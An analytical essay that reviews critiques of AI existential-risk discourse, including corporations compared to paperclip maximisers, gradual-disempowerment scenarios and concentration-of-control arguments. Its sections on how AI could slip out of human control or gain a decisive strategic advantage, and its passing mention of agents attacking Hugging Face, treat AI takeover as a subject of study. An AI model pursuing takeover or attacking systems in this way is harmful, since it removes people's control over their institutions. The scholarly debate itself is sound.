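AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that politicians were distracted. It notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 listed proven risks and left out the collapse of society. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning, then praised voluntary rules designed by the big AI companies. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act. This sequence of events fits the claim of distraction, but it fits ordinary corporate lobbying equally well. But a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

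*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 American state bills from 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It classified 5.4 per cent as concerning AI safety and 2.9 per cent as concerning "frontier" or foundation models, the large general-purpose systems. High-risk automated decisions, such as those about loans or medical care, accounted for 11.7 per cent, and employment for 9.6 per cent. Even if every bill in the first two categories had been about superintelligence, they would have made up less than a tenth of the total.

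The laws that passed, by contrast, closely fit what a critic would expect if fear of catastrophe displaced concern for defendants and borrowers. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) counted 159 new state AI laws that year, while MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144. None of the dozens of comprehensive bills against algorithmic discrimination became law, but California and New York passed laws on the safety of frontier models.

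The retreat seems to have had causes other than worry about superintelligence. Brennen and colleagues attribute it partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Gluck and colleagues add that industry and free-market groups fought broad AI laws as a threat to innovation.

The state laws of 2026 make it look even less likely that superintelligence pushed discrimination aside. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 AI laws passed by 1 July. Fourteen regulated companion chatbots, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado cut back the law it had passed in 2024. Little of the attention this might have freed went to frontier models. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*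 (2026) lists Illinois as only the third state with a law on catastrophic risk from these models, and describes chatbots as the new main focus. If another subject did push discrimination aside, it was more likely chatbots than superintelligence.

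## The argument that corporations already behave like the feared machine

In December 2017, Ted Chiang and Charles Stross compared companies to the kind of AI that people fear. People who repeat the comparison often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that companies resemble a single-minded optimiser, which pushes one quantity as high as it will go and ignores everything else. The second is that companies are therefore the real danger. The third is that fear of the machine is projection, in which people see their own faults in something else. Chiang makes all three claims, while Stross mostly wants to use the resemblance to make forecasts. The resemblance could be real even if the other two claims were false.

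### Chiang on insight

Chiang asks why a surprising number of technologists take Musk's strawberry-picking machine seriously when most people find it absurd. These technologists imagine a superintelligence that grows exponentially and destroys its competitors, and Chiang points out that every technology startup wishes it could do this. They could have imagined a kindly genie instead, or a mathematician who proves theorems too abstract for anyone to follow. One of his examples of corporate behavior is the ride-hailing company Uber. When it wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings.

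Most of the essay is about what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition, as when a patient knows he is mentally ill. Chiang used to find it odd that the machines in these stories could solve any problem but never asked whether their plan was a good idea, as almost every adult has done. Then he decided that machines without insight already exist in the form of corporations. He writes that the people who run companies are presumably capable of insight, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it and they learn to accept the market's judgment of what is good in place of their own.

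Governments could supply the oversight that companies lack, but Chiang says the internet is almost entirely unregulated. He finds it ironic that people want to make future machines "friendly" when nobody made sure that the goals of Facebook and Amazon matched the public good. He worries most about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which avoid antitrust scrutiny because they don't raise prices for consumers. He wants to keep capitalism, but he wants companies to have the kind of awakening that makes a person rethink his priorities.

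This remedy doesn't fit the diagnosis very well. If the market punishes managers who stop to reflect, urging them to reflect won't change their conduct for long. The regulation that Chiang mentions in passing would probably do more.

The comparison also weakens Chiang's case against fearing the machine. He says a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. But Uber's managers could presumably see that the loans were bad for many borrowers, and the scheme went ahead. A machine might likewise understand exactly what people want and have no reason to act on it, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows. Cleverness didn't stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face either.

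### Stross on slow AI

Stross told his audience in Leipzig that companies are a form of AI, and that AI is therefore centuries old. He dated its development to some time between 1553 and 1844, when the British government passed an act that let anyone register a company for a fee. Before then, founders had needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Stross points out that a company is a legal person with goals and a life cycle. A typical company in the S&P 500 share index lasted 60 years in the 1950s and less than 20 by 2017. A company can also replace any of its staff, including the chief executive.

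Whatever a company sells, it must bring in money or go bankrupt or fall to a bigger competitor. In the written text of the talk, Stross calls this instrumental convergence, the idea that Bostrom applies to machines. Companies usually bring in money by selling their product, but they may also try to change the rules in their favour. Stross's main example is the car, which needed fuel pipelines, suburban roads and laws against jaywalking. Companies paid lobbyists to get such laws. Ernest Marples, the British transport minister behind the railway closures of the 1960s, made a fortune from shares in a firm that built motorways. Stross counts the 1.25 million people who die on the roads each year as a side effect of the drive to sell cars.

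He also credits regulation with making cars safer. Seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, nor were crumple zones in the 1970s. But regulators fail in two ways. In regulatory capture, they come to serve the industry they supervise, often because only insiders understand it. Stross cites Ajit Pai, the head of the American communications regulator, who had been a lawyer for the telephone company Verizon. In regulatory lag, the rules arrive too late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices appeared in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track visitors.

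Stross uses this history to forecast what AI will do. He argues that if companies are hard to control by law, software that changes faster than legislators can convene will be even harder. The first danger he lists is propaganda that uses people's social media records to target the voters who are easiest to persuade. He expects elections to go to whoever can buy the most trolls unless social media companies learn to identify such propaganda. He admits he doesn't know how to regulate these technologies.

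Stross's use of the comparison gives people more reason to worry about machines. He doubts that self-directed AI will arrive soon, but if he is wrong, his point about regulatory lag becomes much more serious.

### Testing the resemblance on Uber

Uber appears in both Chiang's essay and Stross's talk, so it makes a fair test of how far a company resembles the paperclip machine.

Corporations and the feared machine are most alike in their goals. Uber arranged car loans to increase its number of drivers, and it seems to have given little weight to the borrowers' welfare. According to Stross, it also subsidised its drivers to put competing firms out of business. It gave up money to gain control of the market, much as the paperclip machine would acquire electricity before making more paperclips. But Stross concedes that real companies have several aims at once, including whatever the person in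 charge wants. A manager may also turn down a profitable plan for fear of going to prison.

A company's speed depends on the task, and it can outdo any individual at work that it can divide among many people. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Boeing, whose airliners are far better than any that one of its engineers could design. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player. Uber can match passengers with cars in many cities at once, but its directors can't think faster than other people, whereas software might both work in many places at once and think faster than people.

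Uber can copy its app for almost nothing, but it can't copy drivers, so it needed the loans. If a paperclip machine needed more workers, it could run more copies of itself. According to Arbital's entry, the copies could cooperate perfectly, while a company's people misunderstand one another and work toward different goals. Companies also show little interest in improving how they think. When they try, they tend to get more bureaucracy instead of better executives.

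A company's dependence on human staff is probably the most important difference. Drivers can strike or work for a competitor, and engineers can resign or talk to a journalist. The Arbital entry points out that even tobacco companies, which have sometimes behaved psychopathically towards outsiders, consist of people who might refuse to become paperclips. A company that needs humans can't get rid of all of them, but this does little to protect everybody else, since tobacco companies found plenty of staff while their customers were dying.

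The law does constrain Uber, but slowly. In December 2017, eight years after the company began, the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross complains that taxi drivers can go hungry in that time. Still, courts can punish managers as well as companies, so a manager who had a rival's chief executive murdered would take most of the risk and receive only part of the benefit. A company also has to deal with governments, competitors and trading partners whose people are as clever as its own. A superintelligent paperclip machine would have no equals, and there might be no manager to put on trial.

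Uber therefore resembles the machine much more in its goals than in its abilities. This is enough to support a complaint about the loans, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be safe. Arbital's entry calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first arguing that superintelligence is harmless or improbable. This demand is reasonable for anyone who calls companies the *real* danger, because the word implies that the other danger is unreal, but it asks too much of someone who only wants protection for borrowers and has no view about superintelligence.

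### Alexander's reply and the charge of projection

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered Chiang in January 2018. He had read the essay under the headline "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism", which is blunter than anything in Chiang's text. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* went further and said the catastrophe Musk predicted had already arrived.

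Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agrees that corporations resemble the feared machine and thinks the resemblance extends beyond companies. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for getting elected. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. Alexander expects a superintelligence to be in a similar position.

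He denies that this makes fear of AI absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he writes, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one. The example is a good answer to the claim that AI is harmless because it resembles a corporation. If anything, the existence of one powerful optimiser with bad side effects makes it easier to believe that another could exist.

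Alexander is also wary of the charge of projection, which he says he is reluctant to make even about his own patients unless he knows them very well. If a patient says that her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she hates them herself, and later learn that the husband is abusing them. Alexander adds that such explanations are easy to invent. For example, a critic could say that black holes are just physicists' image of themselves, because Einstein was a superstar who helped science departments take resources from the humanities.

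Alexander also argues from history that the theory can't have begun as a projection by the heads of Silicon Valley companies. It came from Bostrom in Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who Alexander thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the billionaires did. Alexander doesn't quite answer Chiang here, because Chiang asks why technologists find the theory convincing, whoever thought of it.

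Chiang's own evidence also counts against his claim that ruthless businessmen feared AI because they saw themselves in it. He considers whether big technology companies were spreading fear of AI to distract people from their own conduct, but rejects the idea because Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was complacent about AI. Zuckerberg ran a company whose motto had been "Move fast and break things". If Chiang's claim were right, Zuckerberg should have been one of the most frightened, and Bostrom, who had never run a technology company, should have been one of the calmest. A proper test would compare the fears of many executives with the way they run their companies.

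It is less clear whether Stross makes the same charge. OneMerlin, a commenter on Alexander's post, thought he did not, and that he used the comparison only as a historical guide to what AI might do. Boing Boing thought he meant that the heads of technology companies were projecting fears of their own businesses onto computers. In the talk, Stross calls Musk's alarm "curiously mirror-blind". This suggests that Musk failed to notice that his companies resemble the machine, but not that the resemblance caused his fear. OneMerlin's reading seems closer to the text.

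Another reader, komponisto, made the main reply to Alexander, which was that Chiang was arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same kinds of reasons that billionaires give for fearing AI. In komponisto's reading, this could be an argument that AI is safe only if capitalism were safe too, and Chiang believes it isn't. A third reader, yodelyak, added that companies that care mainly about money are the most likely to build a runaway machine, so making them less single-minded would also reduce the risk from AI.

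Komponisto is right about most of the essay. But Chiang also writes that the fears don't necessarily "reflect a real threat", because the methods behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, weren't useful for physical tasks such as scrambling eggs. Alexander was entitled to object to these claims about AI, but nothing Chiang says about Uber and Facebook depends on them.

Alexander said under his post that he would respond if Chiang made an argument about AI itself. Chiang made one in his 2021 New Yorker essay on whether computers will make themselves smarter. According to Notre Dame, he found the idea less plausible the more closely he looked at its assumptions. Whether his doubts are right does not depend on whether companies resemble machines.

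Some of Alexander's readers also asked why anyone would single out corporations. One argued that a communist regime would be better than a company at making a whole society serve a single goal, however much suffering that caused.

### Companies in Bostrom's and Russell's books

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "collective superintelligence" that would consist of many smaller intellects, and he treats firms and countries as existing examples of collective intelligence that fall well short of it. In chapter 12 he adds that firms and states, although they consist largely of humans, can for some purposes count as agents in their own right. Such an agent's goals depend on how its members are organised as well as on what they want. Bostrom is looking in that chapter for ways to arrange the parts of an AI so that they keep one another in check, not asking whether today's companies pursue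 the right goals.

Russell compares corporations to the feared machine in *Human Compatible*. His older point about objectives that leave something out also applies to a company that counts its profit but not the waste it puts in a river. His remedy, a machine that is unsure what people want, is harder to apply to companies, because shareholders usually know they want a return on their investment.

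### From companies to human culture

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, extended the comparison to human culture as a whole. In *The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society* (2019), she describes superintelligence as what happens when a system learns how to learn. It may then improve so fast that ordinary people can't understand it, and may develop subgoals that nobody intended. She thinks futurists are wrong to treat this as only a possible future, because it is an excellent description of human culture over the 10,000 years since the invention of writing. Global warming and the loss of species are among that culture's unintended results. She also cites List and Pettit, who in 2011 called corporations and governments AI, and concludes that the problem of superintelligence is "real but not special to AI".

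Bryson is less worried about a machine acting by itself. She calls it ludicrous to imagine a chess program that shoots the people who switch it off at night, since no one has built a chess program that can fire a gun or represent anything beyond the board, except perhaps time. Designers decide what a system can perceive and do. The Hugging Face attack makes this less reassuring, because OpenAI's agents had access to far more than a chessboard, but it also supports her view that people are responsible.

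She also describes how a company could become harder to hold to account. In 2016 the European Parliament considered treating robots or AI systems as "e-persons" that could pay tax. Bryson calls this a terrible idea because a company could automate part of its business, split off the automated part as a separate legal person, and so limit what it owed in taxes and damages. Uber, for instance, might make its dispatching software an e-person with hardly any money and leave an injured passenger to sue the software.

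The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research drew a more hopeful conclusion in a talk at Harvard on 19 November 2025. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are superintelligences that already surround us, because they can do things no individual can. He thinks that when engineers separate AI from people, it becomes less useful, and also dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable.

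Weyl's model of a better system is kaizen, a method of factory management that Japan adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process, which helped them improve their own part of it. He also admires Polis, a tool the Taiwanese government uses to show where people with different political views agree. Such tools build what he calls common knowledge, the things that people know and know that others know. The Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It’s Social* (2025) reports his warning that AI systems trained in divided societies inherit those societies' instability.

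Stretching the comparison this far can obscure who holds power. If a government and a car company are both simply superintelligences, it is easy to miss that voters can dismiss the government but most of the company's workers can't dismiss its board. A worker who improves the assembly line under kaizen still doesn't decide who keeps the profit.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper by AI alignment researchers, makes the related argument that humanity could lose control of its future without any machine staging a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though not completely or always justly. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work, and Kulveit and colleagues think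 this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

Their everyday example is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because she works too. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI does the work instead, money will stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses will have less reason to produce what workers want.

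Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why companies would let this happen. A company that insists on close human supervision may lose to one that doesn't. Companies must pay human workers a minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, while AI has few equivalent costs. Companies and workers will also invest less in skills they expect machines to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. The effects would then spread from the economy to politics. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and companies could use their new wealth to win support for further automation.

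In the milder version, people stay prosperous but have less and less say over the economy. In the worse version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

Uber shows how this connects with Chiang and Stross. As long as the company needs drivers, it has to offer them something, even if it is only a bad loan. With driverless cars it could expand without them. If software also did the managers' work, fewer people could refuse an order or go to prison for obeying one. Automation would change two of the points on which Uber least resembled the paperclip machine, copying and staff, so the resemblance could become much closer even if nobody at Uber became greedier.

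Kulveit and colleagues have a higher opinion of present institutions than Chiang does. They acknowledge that past societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but argue that even these societies relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Meeting basic human needs is a very low standard, and a company can do so and still deserve all of Chiang's criticism.

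*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanism behind this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh because both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while Uber still needed drivers and engineers, those workers would keep their power to walk out.

The scenario also raises the question of who would own the automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues note that earlier work often feared a concentration of power in a few people. They add that much of that power could pass to AI systems, which might work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. Uber's shareholders could profit for years before that happened, and a driver who had lost her job would have good reason to care about those years. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They also warn that making each AI system do what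 its designers intend won't be enough, since the software in a driverless Uber could do exactly that and still serve Uber's interests.

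## The argument about who defines the danger

A driver who expects to lose her job to a driverless Uber would list different dangers from a shareholder who expects a bigger dividend. Crawford made a similar point about superintelligence in her 2016 op-ed for the New York Times. In the passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she writes that the loudest voices belong to "affluent white men", and that for them the biggest threat may be "the rise of an artificially intelligent apex predator". She adds that for people who already face bias, the threat is already here. She used the passage to support her claim that superintelligence is a distraction, but it also contains the standpoint argument, that a narrow group has defined the danger by what threatens that group.

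### Bias and authority

Crawford could mean that this group misjudges the danger, or that it has no right to judge for everyone. Suppose the paperclip factory's safety committee consists of directors. They spend the whole budget guarding against a machine that might take over the company, and nothing on the presses that crush workers' fingers. A worker may complain that the directors overrate the machine because nothing else in the building could hurt them. Good evidence that the machine is dangerous would answer this charge of bias. She may also complain that the directors had no authority to decide how much weight injuries should get without asking the press operators. That complaint would stand even if the directors had calculated every risk correctly.

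The privilege of the people giving the warning is not enough to prove bias. Men who held posts at Oxford, MIT or Berkeley wrote the four books, but Steven Pinker, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Page are privileged men too, and none of them shared the alarm. A critic has to show that privilege makes people more likely to fear superintelligence, and to fear it more than the arguments justify. Chiang's claim of projection had the same problem.

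The claim about authority rests on other premises. It assumes that which danger to tackle first depends on what people value as well as on how probable each danger is, that the people giving the warning influence what donors and governments do, and that everyone who will live with the results deserves a say. Crawford didn't spell out these premises, but later critics did.

### Intelligence and the right to rule

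*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) offers a historical explanation of why privileged people might fear a cleverer machine. It argues that people have often used the concept of intelligence to justify ruling others. Stephen Cave, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, presented the paper a month before *The Precipice* came out.

Cave's history begins in Greece, where Plato proposed that philosophers should be kings because of their mental gifts, then a new idea. His pupil Aristotle used differences in reason to defend the existing order of masters over slaves, men over women and humans over animals. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power on other grounds, such as divine right and inheritance. Cave dates the revival of Aristotle's argument to the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with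 talented ones and colonial powers wanted a moral excuse for conquest. Europeans could claim a duty to govern conquered peoples if those peoples were thought to have weaker minds.

Scientists then looked for numbers to support the ranking. They tried measuring skulls, but that effort had failed by the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1869 Francis Galton argued that mental ability was hereditary and determined how well people did in life. He later coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock by influencing who had children. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first test resembling a modern IQ test, only to find children who needed special education. American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a way of ranking everybody, and during the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits.

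Carl Brigham of Princeton used the army's results in 1923 to rank "Nordic" people highest and black Americans lowest. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless. By then it had contributed to racial segregation and to stricter immigration laws, which kept out many Jews from eastern and central Europe as the Nazis were gaining strength.

Cave thinks this history helps explain why people in the West imagine intelligent machines as masters. If a culture has long taught that the cleverest are born to rule, the people at the top have the most to lose when something cleverer appears. They must either give way to it or give up the idea that justified their position. People who already live under others who claim to be superior may be less alarmed by the prospect of another.

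The history shows that powerful people repeatedly used claims about intelligence to defend their power, but not that those claims cause anyone's fear of superintelligence. Cave doesn't compare the fears of people who believe in a natural ranking of minds with those of people who reject it. The studies of prejudice he cites are about how students and teachers associate intelligence with race and don't cover machines.

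Bostrom's main point also differs from Aristotle's, because he argues that superior intelligence could give a machine the power to rule, while Aristotle thought that superior reason gave a man the right to rule. Bostrom doesn't assume the machine would rule well, since his orthogonality thesis is that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. Undark recounts Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers who flood an anthill while building a dam, which would drown the ants whether or not the engineers had any right to the valley.

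Colonial history could even make the fear more reasonable. Cave quotes an account of how Victorians used the supposed backwardness of the Tasmanians to excuse exterminating them, and he notes that H. G. Wells imagined aliens treating Earth in a similar way. People whose ancestors lost their land to better-armed strangers may find it easier than affluent white men do to picture what more capable newcomers might do. Only surveys could settle whether they worry more, and the American survey of October 2025 doesn't settle it, because warnings about extinction scored poorly in most demographic groups.

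Cave has better evidence about who gets a hearing. In a 2014 article, Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave replies that this seems false unless intelligence includes every human talent, and that even Galton thought achievement also took zeal and hard work. He believes revering intelligence this way keeps people out. One study he cites found fewer women and African Americans in academic disciplines whose members prize brilliance, and women held only about one in five technical jobs at Google and Microsoft. If people have to be thought brilliant to join the debate about AI, and brilliance tends to be associated with white men, white men will do most of the talking. Cave sees the results in worries about jobs, where journalists ask whether AI will ruin lawyers, although much research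 suggests that already marginalised people will suffer more.

He takes no position on whether general intelligence is a sound scientific idea. Someone who doubts that it is could attack Bostrom's argument directly, as Hanson did, without mentioning Galton.

### A critique from inside the field

*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, makes the claim about authority much more explicitly. Cremer was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They posted the paper on 28 December 2021, 21 months after *The Precipice* came out. They call the study of human extinction vital but think their colleagues do it badly.

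They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism (favouring the use of technology to become more than human), total utilitarianism (seeking the greatest total well-being) and strong longtermism (often putting effects on the far future first). They include *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and *The Precipice* in this approach, though they allow that a particular book may not contain every part of it. They don't list *Human Compatible*.

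Cremer and Kemp's complaints about Bostrom mostly concern his papers. In 2013 he counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. On that definition, people who lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if they had died in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find this wrong, but they have no poll on the question. They do cite a survey in which only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also object to a later paper in which Bostrom considers worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous inventions, because people would disagree strongly about whether that is desirable.

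Cremer and Kemp examine *The Precipice* itself, in which Ord wants humanity to reduce existential risks to a very low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what future to aim for. They think he has the order wrong, because permanent dystopias are among the risks he wants to reduce, and people can't identify a dystopia until they have discussed what makes a future good. Ord writes that "we" will have time to think once humanity is safe, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. They concede that the problem hardly arises with an asteroid, since almost everybody would want to stop one, but it is more serious with AI. Ord recommends research on making advanced AI safe, when he could have recommended a moratorium or a survey of citizens. Cremer and Kemp suspect that he either assumes nobody can stop the technology or wants people to have it.

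They also criticise the field's methods. They say Ord's estimate of the risk from AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers that may be a poor guide to existential risk. They think he and others concentrate on single hazards that could kill everyone, whereas climate scientists also study how exposed and vulnerable people are, and what damage the response might do. For example, a volcanic eruption too small to threaten humanity directly could still cause a catastrophe if it disabled critical infrastructure.

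Cremer and Kemp give evidence that scholars have influence even if they only write papers and don't make decisions themselves. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, had referred to Ord, and a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risk. Funding came from a few very rich people. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, founded by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and since renamed Coefficient Giving, had made $196 million in grants for potential risks from AI. In a 2024 book chapter with the same title as their paper, Cremer and Kemp add that the approach suits elites who are themselves contributing to existential risk.

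These critics want a more diverse field, public surveys, and citizens' assemblies that would consider policies before governments adopt them. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups solve problems more accurately than like-minded experts, so they expect these changes to reduce bias as well as share authority.

Ord and Bostrom's colleagues had reacted to the paper before it was published. In her post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) reports that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Some senior scholars warned that its authors could lose funding, and some people tried to prevent its publication. She didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. William MacAskill replied under the post. He is a philosopher and, like Ord, a prominent figure in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited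 resources. He had only skimmed the paper, but he said he was sorry and offered to fund more criticism. Another person replied that whoever had predicted anger from funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These replies address how people treated the critics but don't defend Bostrom's definition or Ord's Long Reflection.

If researchers censor themselves to keep a donor happy, the donor influences which dangers they study, even without giving orders. Cremer's account is therefore evidence for the claim about authority even if no funder would have retaliated.

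A commenter under Cremer's post made the more substantial objection that the paper ignores how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. A citizens' assembly could easily vote to leave a danger for people who aren't born yet. This is a weakness in the remedy, but it doesn't give philosophers in Oxford a mandate to speak for future generations.

### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published their paper on the "TESCREAL bundle" in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, four years after the last of the books. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, they wanted to know why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with a broad range of abilities like a person's. They blame a set of overlapping ideologies.

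The acronym TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies. Besides transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, it covers extropianism (a libertarian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the belief that self-improving machines will soon transform history), cosmism (the hope of remaking the universe) and rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning). According to the website Globaia's outline of their paper, Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, in which people would choose improvements for themselves instead of having governments impose them. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

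Gebru and Torres refer to Bostrom repeatedly. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and his 2002 paper lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, among existential risks. In the same paper, he observed that IQ scores had been rising and thought such genetic change too slow to matter. Gebru and Torres also cite his estimate of 10⁵⁸ possible future digital people, which appears in *Superintelligence*, and his 2009 remark that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind" if humanity's long-term future survived. They place Ord among the effective altruists and longtermists, and cite *The Precipice* when discussing the idea that humanity's vast potential outweighs present losses.

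One of their examples fits Cave's history uncomfortably well. Cremer reported in 2023 that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring people partly by IQ. Candidates with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only those with an IQ above 120 could gain them. The system also scored people working on AI higher than people working on poverty. Anyone who thinks a small group should not set priorities for everyone has good reason to object to this system, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could escape human control.

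Ozy Brennan, replying as a third party in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the term can reveal shared assumptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, but both expect AI to shape the future and hope humanity's descendants will spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, although plenty of people worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who believed AI might kill everybody within 30 years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

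Brennan is right about extinction, but philosophy matters more for Bostrom's other catastrophes, because only someone who already values technological maturity would regret its absence. Torres thinks advanced technology is likely to cause a global catastrophe and supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which goes further than Ord recommends.

### Whether origins matter

Defenders of the books can answer that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Cremer and Kemp agree that being unrepresentative doesn't make a view wrong. Robert Hart made a similar reply to Crawford in Undark. He wrote that her argument may be valid but misses Bostrom's central worry, which depends on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, not on who fears one.

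This answers most of the claim about bias. If a eugenicist had been the first to warn of an asteroid, astronomers could still have checked its orbit. The risk from AI can't be checked in this way. Ord himself calls the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative", and his figure of one in ten is a judgement. If a hundred people who read the same books and depend on the same donors all say one in ten, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent estimates would be.

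That is a reason to trust the figure less, but not to lower it. Cremer and Kemp note that ordinary citizens are often more cautious than their governments, and that many people complain the public is too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A representative panel might therefore fear superintelligence more than Ord does, and vote to stop work that he would allow. In that case, Crawford's remark would be wrong about bias, though still right about who has the authority to define the danger.

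A correct probability doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, so pointing out that an idea's origin doesn't settle its truth fails to answer the claim about authority. The same problem has arisen in physics. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticizes the managers of experimental facilities for letting the scientists they consulted decide what chance of catastrophe was acceptable, by personal standards that the public might not share. Similarly, the calculation about igniting the atmosphere in 1945 may have been correct, but the people who would have burned had no say in what margin of safety was satisfactory.

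The four authors do give other people some part in the decision. Tegmark invites readers to choose among his futures, and Bostrom's common good principle would have superintelligence serve widely shared ideals. Ord would consult everyone in the Long Reflection, though only after somebody had made the world safe enough to hold it. Russell's machine would give the press operators' preferences the same weight as the directors', but that alone would not let the operators decide whether anyone should build it.

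## The argument that the remedies would concentrate control

Press operators who have no say in whether anyone builds a superintelligence will probably have no say in whom it obeys. Critics who make the concentration argument think that the warnings about AI leave this question open, and some suspect that the people who give the warnings would like the machine to obey them. The argument needs four premises:

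1. The first superintelligence could give whoever commands it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Solving the control problem would make the machine obey that person or group.
3. The remedies for a runaway machine favour a few careful projects, possibly secret ones, or a system that monitors the whole world.
4. Nothing binding restrains whoever ends up in command.

If all four are true, following the books' advice reduces the risk of a runaway machine but increases the risk of a human ruler whom nobody can remove.

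Bostrom also argues that one project could gain such an advantage, so Hanson's doubt that any project could outrun the rest of the world counts against these critics as much as against *Superintelligence*. The claim about obedience is more complicated, because Bostrom and Russell would both prefer a machine that serves everybody. But a technique for giving a machine everybody's wishes as its goal would probably work just as well with one person's wishes, and somebody has to choose which to use.

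The claim about a few careful projects fits Bostrom best. In the race model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, extra teams can make disaster more likely, which is a reason to want fewer of them. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, he also writes that an international project might have to physically isolate its researchers to keep its secrets, and let them communicate with the outside world only through one carefully vetted channel. He adds that a project with few researchers could still answer to many people. All of humanity could sponsor it, for instance through the UN General Assembly, even if it employed a single scientist. A critic would ask how the General Assembly could tell whether the scientist had done what it asked.

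This argument is harder to make against the other three authors. Russell's design standards could apply to any number of companies, though a small one might struggle to pay for approval. Under Tegmark's principles, a superintelligence should not serve only one state or organisation, and Ord mostly recommends research.

### Megalomania and cosplay

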